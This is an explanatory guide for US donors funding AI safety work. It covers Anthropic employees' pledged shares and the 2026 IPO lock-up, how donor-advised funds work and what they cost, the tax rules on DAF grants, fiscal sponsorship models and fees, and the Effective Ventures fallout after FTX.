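### Pledged shares and shares a DAF owns

An employee who pledges shares has promised to give them but still owns them and can't deduct anything yet. The employee can take the deduction once a charity, such as a DAF sponsor, receives the shares. From then on the charity owns them, the employee can't take them back, and any further rise in their value is free of gains tax.

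Press estimates of giving by Anthropic's staff mostly count pledges. TechCrunch estimated in November 2026 that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would bring about $53 billion in matching shares at $95 a share. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the estimate and reports that Anthropic had reserved more than 550 million shares to meet pledges made before September 30. Those shares would be worth about $52 billion at the same price, so the reserve probably covers the company's match but not the employees' own shares.

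If TechCrunch's two figures are right, about two thirds of the pledged stock gets the 3-for-1 match. At the November 23 price, the pledges and the match together would be worth about $70 billion instead of $76 billion.

How much of this stock DAFs already own is unclear. One rough estimate from early 2026 was about 1%.

The seven co-founders' pledges to give away 80% of their equity are even less firm. According to Canelakes, the company's filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. A pledge alone does not entitle a co-founder to a tax deduction, however large it is.

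### The 2026 tender offer

A charity can't pay salaries with shares that a DAF owns but can't yet sell. Manifund (2025) proposed a way around this while Anthropic was still private. In its example, an employee gives Manifund $25,000 of stock, which a 3-for-1 match turns into $100,000. Another donor gives Manifund $100,000 in cash. The two then swap, so the employee can recommend cash grants immediately and the other donor can recommend grants from the stock once Manifund can sell it. If the stock rises fivefold by then, the other donor can recommend $500,000 in grants. Manifund noted in April 2025 that Anthropic was not very interested in the idea and was working on a different arrangement for DAFs.

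Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic opened a tender offer in which current and former employees could sell up to $6 billion of shares, less than two weeks after it completed a funding round at a valuation of $380 billion.

Employees reportedly sold about $5 billion of their own shares, with a limit of $10 million each before tax. Their DAFs reportedly sold only $250 million because of a collective cap. These figures are unofficial and rest partly on private information, and it is unclear whether Anthropic or the DAF provider set the cap. If the figures are correct, some employees who had already donated shares and wanted to turn them into grants had to wait for the company to go public.

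### The November 2026 listing and the lock-up

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 on November 18, 2026, and trading began the next day. The stock opened at $111.50, closed its first day at $97.17 and had fallen to $87.64 by November 23. Employees pledge a number of shares, not a sum of money, so a pledge worth $1 million at the opening price was worth about $786,000 by November 23.

According to Pollard, many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring. Most holders face a lock-up of up to 180 days after the listing, which would end around May 17, 2027, though Canelakes notes that it could end sooner, after the company's first-quarter results. The co-founders' lock-up can last up to 365 days.

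MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the release schedule from the prospectus:

| Date | Shares released, up to |
|---|---|
| First trading day | 315 million |
| December 15, 2026 | 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million |
| January 19, 2027 | 353 million |
| February 2, 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

More shares are released about every two weeks after each earnings report. The first release covered Class A shares held by current and former employees, consultants, officers and directors other than the founders. Later ones include Class N shares. An individual employee, or a DAF that holds shares, can't tell from the totals how many of their own shares will be released on each date. The lock-up and similar agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including shares the company may still issue to holders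 of options and stock units. So few shares fall outside these agreements that DAFs that held Anthropic stock before the listing are probably bound too.

Employees who had a high income in 2026, for example from selling shares in the tender offer, have until December 31 to make gifts they can deduct against that income. They can give cash, listed shares in other companies, or any Anthropic shares that the lock-up has already released. If they wait to give the rest of their Anthropic shares, the deduction falls in 2027, and they can't carry it back to 2026.

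The 30% ceiling can also waste part of the deduction for a large gift. An employee with a steady AGI of $300,000 can deduct at most $90,000 of donated stock a year. If the employee gives $1 million of stock at once, the deductions over that year and the next five can't exceed $540,000, and the other $460,000 expires. Selling some shares in the year of the gift raises the ceiling because the gain adds to AGI. A $1 million gain would bring AGI to $1.3 million and let the employee deduct up to $390,000 in the first year, before the floor. Spreading the gifts over several years also helps, but the stock may fall before the later ones.

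## Using a donor-advised fund

A donor-advised fund (DAF) lets a donor take a deduction in one year and choose the charities later. This makes it useful for bunching gifts and for turning shares into cash grants. But the account costs money to run, and it can't pay some recipients an AI safety donor may want to support.

### Who owns the money

A DAF is an account inside a 501(c)(3) charity, called the DAF sponsor. The largest sponsors include charities set up by investment firms, such as Fidelity Charitable and DAFgiving360 (formerly Schwab Charitable). The Council on Foundations' *Legal Background on the Charitable Purpose of Donor-Advised Funds* reproduces the legal definition, which requires that the account be "owned and controlled by a sponsoring organization". The donor keeps what the IRS calls advisory privileges, meaning they can recommend grants and investments.

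The gift is complete when the money or shares enter the account, so later grants to charities bring no second deduction. The donor can't take the money back, even after losing a job or changing their mind about the cause. According to ThinkAdvisor (2024), the donor needs a written acknowledgment that the sponsor has exclusive legal control over the assets to claim the deduction.

Sponsors normally follow a donor's recommendation to pay an eligible charity. But as the IRS explained in old testimony to Congress, a donor-advised fund is legitimate only if the sponsor has the right to disregard that advice.

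### Choosing a sponsor and funding the account

Chariot, a company that sells DAF services to charities, summarizes the latest industry data on 1,485 US sponsors (*7 Top Takeaways from the New 2025 DAF Report for Nonprofit Fundraisers*). About 53% are community foundations, which mostly serve one city or region, 40% are charities with a single cause or institution, and 7% are national sponsors. A national sponsor is usually the simplest choice for someone who funds AI safety groups in several states.

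Minimums are no longer much of an obstacle. Fidelity advertises no minimum to open an account and a $50 minimum for grants. Daffy, a newer, mainly app-based sponsor, opens accounts from $10. Other sponsors ask for several thousand dollars, so donors should check both minimums before they compare fees.

Most national sponsors routinely accept listed shares. In 2025, listed securities made up 61% of contributions to Fidelity Charitable, cash 31% and assets that don't trade publicly 8%, according to its *Impact Snapshot 2026* (2026). Donors need the sponsor's agreement before giving private shares.

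Fidelity Charitable's *Giving Account Guide* warns that donors may need to start a contribution early for it to arrive by the end of the tax year. They can choose the charities later.

The sponsor then invests the balance, usually in a pool of funds that the donor picks from a list, and any growth is tax-free. Fidelity Charitable's *How it works* gives the example of a $500,000 account in a pool that holds 20% in shares. The yearly fees are $5,250 and the hypothetical growth is $54,154, or almost 11%. That growth figure is based on recent returns and is a poor guide to the next few years. A donor who plans to give everything away within three years has little time to recover from a market fall, and may prefer the pool closest to cash.

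### Recommending a grant

1. Get the charity's legal name and its employer identification number (EIN), the nine-digit tax number that identifies it to the IRS. Names alone are risky, as the Center for AI Safety and its similarly named Action Fund show.
2. Search for the EIN on the sponsor's website and check that the name and address match.
3. Enter the amount and the purpose. "General support" leaves the charity free to spend the grant where it needs the money most.
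4. Decide whether the charity should learn the donor's name. The public usually won't learn it either way, because sponsors don't have to reveal their major donors and report their grants only in aggregate, as Helen Flannery of the Institute for Policy Studies explains in a passage that TaxProf Blog's *The DAF Boom, in Political Context* quotes.
5. Check with the charity that the payment has arrived and that its staff know what it is for.

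A project without its own legal entity has no EIN, so the donor has to enter its fiscal sponsor's. To support AISafety.info, for example, the donor would select Ashgro and write "AISafety.info" in the purpose field. If the donor leaves the field empty, Ashgro may treat the grant as general support for itself. Projects sometimes change sponsors, so donors may want to ask the project for the current EIN and wording before each grant. The same precautions apply to Forethought, the research group that takes gifts through Giving What We Can.

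The purpose field should not name a person who is to receive the money, or the DAF sponsor will probably reject the grant.

### What the tax code penalises

The main legal limits on donor-advised funds date from the Pension Protection Act of 2006, as the accounting firm Baker Tilly explains. Under section 4966 of the tax code, a sponsor that makes an improper grant, called a "taxable distribution," owes a tax of 20% of the amount, and a manager who knowingly agreed to it owes 5%.

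Any grant from a DAF to an individual is a taxable distribution. If a sponsor paid $20,000 to an independent alignment researcher, it would owe $4,000 in tax, and the manager who approved the payment could owe $1,000. Sponsors therefore refuse such requests.

A fund that gives individuals scholarships or travel grants isn't legally a DAF if a committee appointed by the sponsor chooses the recipients on objective criteria and the donors don't control the committee. The donor may sit on the committee but can't pick a friend as a recipient. For most small donors, a regranting programme is a more practical way to support individuals.

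A donor-advised fund (DAF) can legally make grants to organisations that are not public charities if the money serves a charitable purpose and the fund's sponsor exercises expenditure responsibility, the checks and reports that US law requires for such grants. A DAF could therefore pay an advocacy group for an educational report on AI risk. An unrestricted grant to the same group would not qualify if the group could spend it on election campaigns, which are not a charitable purpose. For a foreign charity, the sponsor can replace expenditure responsibility with an equivalency determination, a finding that the charity is equivalent to a US public charity.

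Under Section 4967, if a grant from a DAF gives the donor, the donor's family or an adviser more than an incidental benefit, the person who recommended the grant or received the benefit owes a tax of 125% of the benefit's value. Incidental benefits include a thank-you note or a name on a website, but not a conference place or a salary. A researcher therefore can't put money into a DAF, deduct it and recommend a grant that pays for their own fellowship.

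Many donors make mistakes when paying for fundraising dinners. In the earlier example, the donor should pay the whole $300 for the ticket personally, including the $200 that counts as a gift. In a 2017 notice, the IRS took the view that using a DAF grant for the $200 gives the donor a prohibited benefit, because the grant relieves the donor of part of the price of admission.

A third rule, section 4958, covers direct payments from the account to the donor or the donor's relatives. It treats the whole payment as an excess benefit, even if it is fair pay for work. The recipient has to repay it and also owes a tax of at least 25%.

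### Where sponsors are stricter than the law

Many of the restrictions donors encounter when using a DAF are one sponsor's policy rather than law. Expenditure responsibility takes staff time and leaves the sponsor liable for mistakes, so many sponsors fund only US public charities. Others will fund a foreign organisation if the grant is large enough to justify the work. A donor who hopes to fund an institute in Berlin or an advocacy group in Washington should ask the sponsor whether it allows such grants before contributing, because afterwards the money can't leave the charitable system. The tax code allows transfers between sponsors, so a donor who finds one too restrictive can usually ask it to move the balance to another.

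Sponsors also set their own minimum grants and rules on dormant accounts. The law sets no deadline for making grants, but Fidelity Charitable's *Recommending a grant* sets one of two years. If an account makes no grants in that time, Fidelity Charitable gives 5% of the account's balance to public charities that its trustees approve, and tries to choose ones the donor has supported before. On a $30,000 account, that would be $1,500. One $50 grant every two years appears to be enough to prevent this.

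Fidelity Charitable lets account holders have someone else direct between $50 and $10,000 of their balance. A donor could use this to let a friend who knows AI safety choose an eligible charity.

Sponsors publish these terms in long documents that donors rarely read. Fidelity Charitable's *Program Guidelines* cover contributions, grants, investments, fees and what happens to the account when the donor dies. The donor can name a person or a charity as successor, which is worth considering when opening the account.

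### What a $30,000 account costs

Fidelity Charitable charges an annual administrative fee of 0.60% of the balance or $100, whichever is greater, plus investment fees of 0.015% to 0.91%. Suppose a donor contributes $30,000 and recommends a $10,000 grant at the end of each of three years. The table leaves out investment growth and the small effect of fees on the next year's balance.

| Year | Balance during the year | Administrative fee | Cheapest investment pool | Most expensive pool |
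|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30,000 | $180 | $4.50 | $273 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $120 | $3.00 | $182 |
| 3 | $10,000 | $100 | $1.50 | $91 |
| Total | | $400 | $9 | $546 |

The full cost is between $409 and $946, or 1.4% to 3.2% of the gift. The sponsor deducts it from the account, so the charities receive less. If the account doesn't grow, they would receive at most about $29,591, and the last grant would have to be a little smaller than planned.

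Granting earlier reduces the administrative fees, which fall to about $220 if the donor recommends the first $10,000 grant as soon as the account opens and the others at the start of the second and third years.

For the single donor in the earlier example, who has an AGI of $200,000 and $12,000 of other deductions, these fees are worth paying. Bunching three gifts of $10,000 saves an extra $2,448 in tax. With the cheapest pool, the net cost per dollar that reaches a charity is about $0.81, compared with $0.88 for someone who gives $10,000 every year.

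The $100 minimum annual fee makes small accounts expensive. It exceeds the 0.60% fee on balances below about $16,700 and comes to 5% on a $2,000 balance. The rate is lower for large accounts. Fidelity Charitable's *Giving Account Administrative Fees* lists $4,500 (0.45%) for $1 million and $9,500 (0.19%) for $5 million.

### When a DAF is not worth opening

The new deduction for people who don't itemise excludes gifts to DAFs, so someone who takes the standard deduction and gives $1,000 a year in cash is better off giving it directly. Even the calculator in Fidelity Charitable's *What it costs* can display the message that a DAF "may not make sense for you at this time".

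The case is less clear for a married couple with an AGI of $200,000, $12,000 of other deductions and $10,000 a year to give. If they give directly, they save $440 a year, or $1,320 over three years. If they put $30,000 into a DAF in the first year, their itemised deductions come to $41,000, which is $8,800 above their standard deduction and saves $1,936 at 22%. The DAF saves $616 more than giving directly before fees, but fees reduce that to about $200 with the cheapest pool and turn it into a loss of about $330 with the most expensive.

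The couple could also give the $30,000 directly to charities in the first year and get the same $1,936 with no fees. A DAF is useful only if they want to spread the payments or haven't decided whom to support. A charity may prefer to have three years' money at once.

Donating appreciated stock can justify opening a donor-advised fund even for people who don't itemise. The couple in the earlier example avoided $1,200 of capital gains tax, and the administrative fee would be only about $100 if they granted the proceeds within a year. If the charity has its own brokerage account, they can give it the stock directly and avoid the fee too.

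Donors should also avoid putting money into the DAF if they may want to give it to an individual, a company or a campaign group.

### The dispute over payouts

Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person or family, must spend at least 5% of their assets on charitable purposes each year (Fortune, 2026). DAFs have no such requirement. A donor can deduct $1 million today and leave it in the account for decades, so the public pays for the tax relief long before any charity uses the money.

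*The annual DAF report 2025* (Heist, Vance-McMullen and colleagues, 2025) uses sponsors' IRS filings and has the latest full data, which cover the 2024 financial year. According to the figures TaxProf Blog quotes, DAFs received $89.64 billion, granted $64.89 billion (up 19.0%) and ended the year with $326.45 billion in assets (up 27.5%). The payout rate was 25.3%, about five times the legal minimum for foundations.

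This rate depends heavily on how one calculates it. National Philanthropic Trust's *The 2024 DAF Report* (2024) sets out the usual method, which divides the year's grants by the assets at the end of the previous year. Money that enters and leaves an account within the year counts toward the grants but not the assets, which pushes the rate up. Dividing the same grants by the assets at the end of 2024 gives 19.9%.

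| Group | Grants divided by | Payout rate |
|---|---|---|
| All DAFs, 2024 | Assets at the start of the year | 25.3% |
| All DAFs, 2024 | Assets at the end of the year | 19.9% |
| Four of the largest sponsors, 2025 | Assets held | 14.6% |
| DAFs at universities and hospitals, 2024 | As reported by Chariot | 10.4% |
| Private foundations, 2024 | As reported by Chariot | 8.1% |

*Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026), a report critical of donor-advised funds from the left-leaning Institute for Policy Studies, calculates that the four large sponsors held $6.84 for every $1 they granted. The ratio ranged from $5.33 at DAFgiving360 to $8.73 at National Philanthropic Trust. Since 2017 the sponsors' assets have grown about 64% faster than their grants. Collins and colleagues consider this hoarding at a time when many charities are losing funds and facing more demand.

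Growing assets alone don't prove that donors are hoarding. In a year like 2024, when the stock market rose by a fifth and new contributions jumped by 37%, balances will grow faster than grants even if every donor gives steadily. A more serious problem is that some grants go from one DAF to another and count as payouts although no working charity has received anything. The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts these transfers at billions of dollars a year, and Chariot explains that the IRS data don't separate them from other grants. The true payout rate is therefore lower than 25.3%, by an unknown amount.

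Sponsors answer that their donors pay out a far larger share of assets than foundations do. National Philanthropic Trust points out that the overall payout rate has been above 20% in every year on record. In 2023, DAFs granted almost half as much as private foundations spent, with about a sixth of the assets. Fidelity Charitable's *2026 Giving Report* (2026) reports $18.3 billion in grants for 2025, up 23%, with an average of 12.3 grants per account. DAFgiving360 reports that its grants rose by more than 34% to nearly $8.9 billion in the year to June 2025.

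These averages can't settle the argument because they reveal little about the typical account. The average DAF held about $455,000 in 2024, excluding the tiny accounts used in workplace giving schemes, while the median at Fidelity Charitable is around $25,000. A few very large accounts therefore dominate the totals. If their donors grant generously, the overall payout rate will look high even if many other accounts grant nothing.

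For the same reason, the effect of a payout rule would depend on where it applied. A 5% minimum for each sponsor would change almost nothing, since most sponsors already exceed it easily. A minimum for each account would affect idle accounts but not the donor who pays out $30,000 over three years. *The Case for Ranking Donor-Advised Funds*, an August 2026 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, proposes a voluntary alternative, a public ranking of sponsors by the share of their assets they pay out. The ranking might put pressure on sponsors, but it still would not show differences between accounts.

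Until the law changes, donors decide how quickly the money in their DAFs is granted. An organisation that needs to pay staff this spring can't use money that a donor plans to grant eventually. Someone who opens a DAF for AI safety could set a date for emptying the account, or schedule the grants when making the contribution.

### Where the DAF regulations stand

Parts of the 2006 law still lack final regulations. On November 14, 2023, the IRS (2023) proposed regulations on taxable distributions. The proposal mainly defines what counts as a DAF, who counts as a donor's adviser and which payments the 20% tax applies to. It would not introduce a required payout.

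The proposed definition is broad. According to *Proposed Rule*, a summary by the Council on Foundations, an association of US grantmakers, donors could have advisory privileges even if they never give advice. A personal investment adviser who manages both the donor's own money and the DAF could count as a donor-adviser, and paying that adviser from the account would then be a problem.

Under this broad definition, a fiscally sponsored AI safety project's account could count as a DAF if a major donor also helps decide how the project spends its money. The sponsor might then owe tax on a stipend to a researcher. The proposal exempts accounts that support a single public charity, but not if they pay third parties on the charity's behalf. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Treasury and IRS 2025-2026 Priority Guidance Plan* notes that comments on the proposal raised significant problems, including for fiscal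 sponsors.

Three years later, the Treasury has still not finalised the rules. It kept them on its work plan for 2025–26 but removed other DAF projects, according to EY's *IRS and Treasury 2025-2026 Priority Guidance Plan includes various projects* (2025). In May 2026 the Council on Foundations (2026) urged the Treasury to finish them and to propose companion rules on prohibited benefits, since the two sets work together.

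The next plan was released on September 29, 2026. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Treasury and IRS 2026-2027 Priority Guidance Plan* (2026), which lists a selection of the plan's projects, does not include the final regulations. It instead lists "guidance" on "certain donor advised fund arrangements" under section 4966 and the section on charities' annual reports to the IRS. The Treasury may have narrowed the project to particular arrangements or to reporting, but the wording is too vague to be sure. The selection also includes guidance on how charities report fiscal sponsorships.

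The law firm Morgan Lewis (2023) explains that the proposed rules would bind sponsors only for tax years ending after the final version appears, though taxpayers may rely on them before then. The taxes on grants to individuals and on benefits to donors are already in the statute, so they apply now.

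## Funding a project through a fiscal sponsor

A donor can deduct a gift for a project that has no charitable status by giving to the project's fiscal sponsor. The sponsor either spends the money on the project's work or grants it to the people who run the project, and keeps a fee, typically 4% to 15%. The deduction floor and ceilings and the rules on donated shares are the same as for gifts to any other public charity.

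Sponsorship also lets a project receive money it couldn't otherwise get. Some donor-advised funds and private foundations pay only public charities, and a small or temporary project often can't justify the cost of becoming one, according to Ashgro's *FAQs*. The law firm Venable (2021) notes that a new charity can also raise money through a sponsor while it waits for the IRS to recognise it.

The donor's tax deduction depends on the sponsor's control over the money. *Fiscal sponsorship information*, published by the Bush Foundation, an American grantmaker, lists what the agreement between sponsor and project must contain. The project has to further the sponsor's own charitable purposes, the sponsor must keep "complete discretion and control over the use of funds", and the agreement must include terms for ending the arrangement. The sponsor can't be legally obliged to spend the money for the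 project's benefit. A donor therefore can't insist that a particular team gets the money, though a sponsor that diverted gifts without good reason would soon lose its projects.

### Part of the sponsor, or a separate entity

The two main forms of sponsorship are called Model A and Model C, labels from Gregory Colvin's book *Fiscal Sponsorship: 6 Ways to Do It Right*.

In Model A, the project is legally part of the sponsor. The sponsor owns all the project's assets, owes all its debts and employs its staff, as Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship* explains. The sponsor's fee is an internal charge, because it comes from a fund the sponsor already owns.

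Suppose three people who study how language models represent goals join Ashgro, which generally uses Model A. Ashgro hires the project's leader as an employee, receives the gifts, and handles the accounts and tax filings. If a contractor sues over an unpaid bill, Ashgro is the defendant. The sponsor may also own the team's code and papers. Under the terms in Superbloom's *Fiscal Sponsorship Overview* (2026), for example, the sponsor owns the intellectual property that a Model A project creates unless a written agreement provides otherwise.

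In Model C, the project is a separate legal entity. The sponsor receives gifts for the project and grants it the money for work the sponsor has approved. The entity owns what it buys, employs its own staff and is responsible for its own debts. The sponsor must still ensure that its grants serve a charitable purpose. Department of Bioregion, a sponsor that offers both forms, recommends Model C for established organisations that want to run their own operations.

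The IRS accepted this kind of arrangement in 1968, in Revenue Ruling 68-489. A charity can pay organisations that are not tax-exempt and keep its own exemption if it limits the payments to specific projects that further its own purposes, keeps control and discretion over the money, and keeps records showing that the money went to charitable uses. A sponsor that passes on every gift automatically and never checks how the money was used does not meet these conditions, which puts its donors' deductions at risk.

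Model C usually costs less because the project handles more of its own administration. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) gives typical fees of 10–15% for Model A and 4–9% for Model C. One sponsor of library and publishing projects charges 15% for Model A and 10% for Model C to projects that join after June 2026, according to Educopia's *Fiscal Sponsorship*. A Model C project still has to pay for its own payroll, accounts and insurance, so the lower fee doesn't necessarily leave more of each gift for research.

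Three researchers without an organisation will normally need Model A. Model C suits a group that already has a company or association, perhaps abroad, but can't receive tax-deductible gifts from Americans.

### Sponsors that take AI safety projects

The *Founder Toolkit* listed seven fiscal sponsors for AI safety projects in March 2026. Some specialise in the field and others take almost any charitable work.

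Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, offers the widest range of help. According to Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*, its team can handle money and compliance, recruit staff, apply for British and American work visas, organise events and review grant applications. Its fee typically starts at 14%. Past projects include Epoch, which studies trends in AI, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

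SparkWell, a programme of the non-profit Anti Entropy, sponsors projects for 6, 12 or 24 months, after which they leave as independent organisations. SparkWell's *Fees* sets the charge at 7% of the money a project raises, with a minimum of $10,000 over the project's whole stay. The fee pays for bookkeeping, a bank account, monthly meetings with an adviser and help with setting up the new organisation.

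Ashgro works mainly with small AI safety projects, from a single researcher with a grant to a new policy group of five people. It handles accounting, legal and tax compliance, and gives project leaders an online portal that shows how much money they have left. The fee is usually 5–10% of revenue, depending on the project's size, number of employees and complexity.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) mostly helps university researchers, who often struggle to spend grant money quickly through their university. In 2023 BERI offered successful applicants free help with tasks such as buying equipment and software or hiring outside experts. It is a US public charity and has ANBI status, according to BERI's *Transparency*, so taxpayers in the Netherlands can also deduct gifts to it.

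Players Philanthropy Fund is a large general sponsor with about 600 projects, and it offers both Model A and Model C. It charges 6% of deposits and asks for an annual budget of at least $30,000, according to the Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Players Philanthropy Fund*. The fund's *Frequently Asked Questions* says there may be other charges.

| Sponsor | Fee | Size and entry conditions | Work outside the US |
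|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | From 14% | Projects have averaged $1.3 million of spending | Hires through a British entity or local employers of record |
| SparkWell | 7% of money raised, minimum $10,000 | At least six months; funding confirmed or likely | Hires through an employer of record |
| Ashgro | 5–10% of revenue | Meant for projects too small to run their own charity | Most countries |
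| BERI | Free to accepted academics (2023) | University researchers | Has worked with groups at British universities |
| Players Philanthropy Fund | 6% of deposits | $30,000 a year | Projects in 35 countries |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% of spending | $100,000 a year | Has hosted a partnership with a team in Oxford |

An employer of record is a company that legally employs someone on another organisation's behalf. It lets an American sponsor pay a researcher in São Paulo, for example, without setting up a Brazilian subsidiary. One of SparkWell's first projects was AI Safety Brazil, which works with the Brazilian government and civil society.

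For a project that raises and spends $200,000, Players Philanthropy Fund would charge $12,000, SparkWell $14,000, Ashgro between $10,000 and $20,000, and Rethink Priorities at least $28,000. The extra $14,000 or so for Rethink Priorities is good value for a project that has to hire five people in three countries, but not for a single researcher who needs only a salary and a laptop.

For small projects, SparkWell's minimum fee matters more than its 7% rate. A project that raises $40,000 pays the $10,000 minimum, or 25%, and the effective rate falls to 7% only when a project raises about $143,000. The $40,000 project would pay $2,400 at Players Philanthropy Fund and at most $4,000 at Ashgro's usual rates.

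Getting a sponsor can be difficult. By the end of 2025, Rethink Priorities had received 195 expressions of interest in sponsorship and supported 15 projects. SparkWell accepts only applicants who have funding or can show they are likely to get it. A project that has no large funder yet may therefore have no sponsor through which small donors could give. Regranting programmes such as Manifund's can sometimes provide the first money.

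A small American project can also set up its own non-profit corporation instead of using a sponsor. If it expects to take in no more than $50,000 a year, it can usually apply for 501(c)(3) status on Form 1023-EZ, a short version of the normal application. If it files within 27 months of forming and the IRS approves, its status goes back to the date it formed. The project then pays no sponsor's fee, but it needs a board and has to do its own accounts and annual filings. Until the IRS approves the application, donors can't be sure of their deduction.

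A sponsor's tax status also limits what its projects can do. Ashgro can't host a campaign for a candidate, even one who promises to regulate AI, and it can devote only a limited share of its work to influencing legislation. A paper supporting a particular AI safety bill counts toward that limit, while non-partisan policy research doesn't. A group that wants to lobby heavily needs a different funding channel.

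### How much of a $5,000 gift reaches the project

A sponsor that charges a 7% fee passes on $4,650 of a $5,000 gift to the project, and one that charges 14% passes on $4,300. The fee can exceed the donor's tax saving. The table compares the two amounts for two donors who each have a marginal rate of 24%. The first itemises anyway and has already passed the 0.5% floor with other gifts, so the $5,000 gift saves $1,200. The second is the single donor from the earlier example, who has an AGI of $200,000, $12,000 of other deductions and no other gifts, and saves only $240.

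| | 7% fee | 14% fee |
|---|---|---|
| Fee on $5,000 | $350 | $700 |
| Reaches the project | $4,650 | $4,300 |
| Net cost per $1, if the donor saves $1,200 | $0.82 | $0.88 |
| Net cost per $1, if the donor saves $240 | $1.02 | $1.11 |

If *s* is the tax saved as a share of the gift and *f* is the fee, then:

net cost of a sponsored gift = (1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*)

When *s* is smaller than *f*, the result is more than $1, so a direct gift without tax relief would get more money to the project at the same cost to the donor. This comparison slightly understates the sponsor's value, because the fee pays for payroll and accounts that the project would otherwise have to buy. The people who run the project might also owe income tax on money they receive directly. Even so, the deductible route may not be cheaper for a donor who saves only $240.

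How a sponsor calculates its fee also affects how much of a gift reaches the project. Convergence Analysis charges 7% of what a project spends, not of what it receives. If the fee is added on top of each dollar spent, a $5,000 gift pays for about $4,673 of work, and any money left over when the project ends incurs no fee. At SparkWell, a project that will raise $100,000 in total owes the $10,000 minimum with or without another $5,000 gift, so the whole gift adds to the project's budget, even though SparkWell deducts 7% when the money arrives.

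### What to check before giving

The donor should first find out which organisation legally receives the money, since the name on the donation page is often the project's. For example, the Align AI Charitable Foundation describes itself as a non-profit foundation, but further down, its page on the donation platform Every.org lists the Edward Charles Foundation as its host. The receipt should therefore carry the Edward Charles Foundation's name and tax number. Some sponsors make the legal recipient harder to spot. Players Philanthropy Fund, for instance, lets donors write cheques to the project's own name, so that the project looks like an independent foundation.

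With the sponsor's tax number, the donor can look it up in the IRS's Tax Exempt Organization Search. BERI's, for instance, is 81-4820272.

As with a DAF grant, the donor should state the purpose of the gift in writing, either in the donation form or in an email that the sponsor acknowledges, and should not name a person to be paid. Good wording names the project and its purpose, such as "for AISafety.info, or for similar public education about AI risk if the project closes".

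Sponsors don't always publish their exact fee, and the project may have negotiated its own. The donor can ask the project's leader what percentage the sponsor takes, whether there is a minimum, and whether card or platform charges are also deducted. A fund that makes grants may have its own costs on top of the sponsor's fee. *The Fund For AI Safety*, which Ashgro hosts, says it uses part of each contribution for its own operations.

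Finally, the donor should ask what happens to unspent money if the project ends or changes sponsor. Under Model A the money belongs to the sponsor, so neither the donor nor the departing team can simply take it back. A good agreement commits the sponsor to transfer the balance to another charity that will continue the work, or to use it for a similar purpose. It should also cover code, data and the project's name. Either side can end an agreement with Players Philanthropy Fund at 60 days' notice, which gives a project little time to find a new sponsor. A donor who gives $30,000 to a project that may not last could pay it in instalments, but this gives up the tax advantage of bunching unless the donor first puts the full amount in a DAF.

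### The end of Effective Ventures

The largest risk of Model A comes from the sponsor's other projects. Effective Ventures was the main fiscal sponsor in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much of the early work on AI safety. It consisted of two charities with separate boards, one in Britain and one in the United States. They grew out of an umbrella organisation created in 2011 for two young projects, Giving What We Can and the careers service 80,000 Hours.

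By November 2022 Effective Ventures housed about a dozen projects, with combined budgets of more than $100 million. They included the Centre for the Governance of AI; BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety; and EA Funds, which pools donations and makes grants. Others, such as a magazine and a conference venue near Oxford, had little to do with AI. Three individual researchers also worked under Effective Ventures.

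The charities' management hadn't grown with their projects. Neither charity had a chief executive, so boards of part-time trustees made the main decisions. One in-house lawyer, who started in July 2022, covered every project that operated in Britain, and the American charity had no full-time in-house lawyer.

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. A jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. FTX and its foundation had given Effective Ventures millions of dollars and promised more, and two Effective Ventures trustees also held positions at the foundation. FTX's bankruptcy estate, which recovers money for its creditors, could demand the gifts back.

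The estate's claims were against the two charities, because the projects had no legal existence of their own. Projects that had taken no FTX money were therefore part of the same defendant as those that had. Some projects had also spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. In effect, they had spent Effective Ventures' general funds, which nobody had allocated to them, and there was no clear procedure for a project that ran out of money.

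The legal danger also affected daily work. On lawyers' advice, Effective Ventures required staff and trustees in every project to get central approval before speaking publicly about FTX. It relaxed the rule in February 2023, but some people stayed silent for much longer. The leadership later acknowledged that this had damaged trust but was still unsure whether the policy had been a mistake, since a careless statement by one project could have led to a lawsuit against all of them. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, also opened an inquiry into the British charity and found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over the FTX money.

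In December 2023, Effective Ventures announced that the two charities had paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The payment came entirely from FTX money and from gifts whose donors had agreed to their use in the settlement. An investigation by the law firm Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. The investigation and related work cost more than $750,000 in legal fees.

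In the same announcement, Effective Ventures said that all its projects would become independent, which it expected to take one to two years. Most of the projects wanted to leave. They also disagreed about how much risk to accept, because some made grants or sought publicity and others did neither, so every compromise suited some of them badly. The trustees spent more time on their duties than trustees of a typical charity do, but had less time for each project.

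Leaving the sponsor took a lot of work because each project needed a new legal entity, a board, bank accounts and staff contracts, often in two countries. Giving What We Can now has its own charities. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports local groups, decided to leave together with EA Funds as a single organisation, with a target date of July 1, 2025. EA Funds planned to stop processing new grant recommendations for two months during the move, so applicants approved in that time would have to wait until August for their money.

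Effective Ventures' leaders still thought fiscal sponsors were useful, but concluded that a sponsor should decide how much risk it will accept and tell projects before they join. They also regretted not hiring experienced finance and legal staff before the crisis, when it would have been cheaper. The charities began to check the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000. The leaders doubted that these checks would have exposed FTX, because detecting the fraud would probably have required an expert financial audit.

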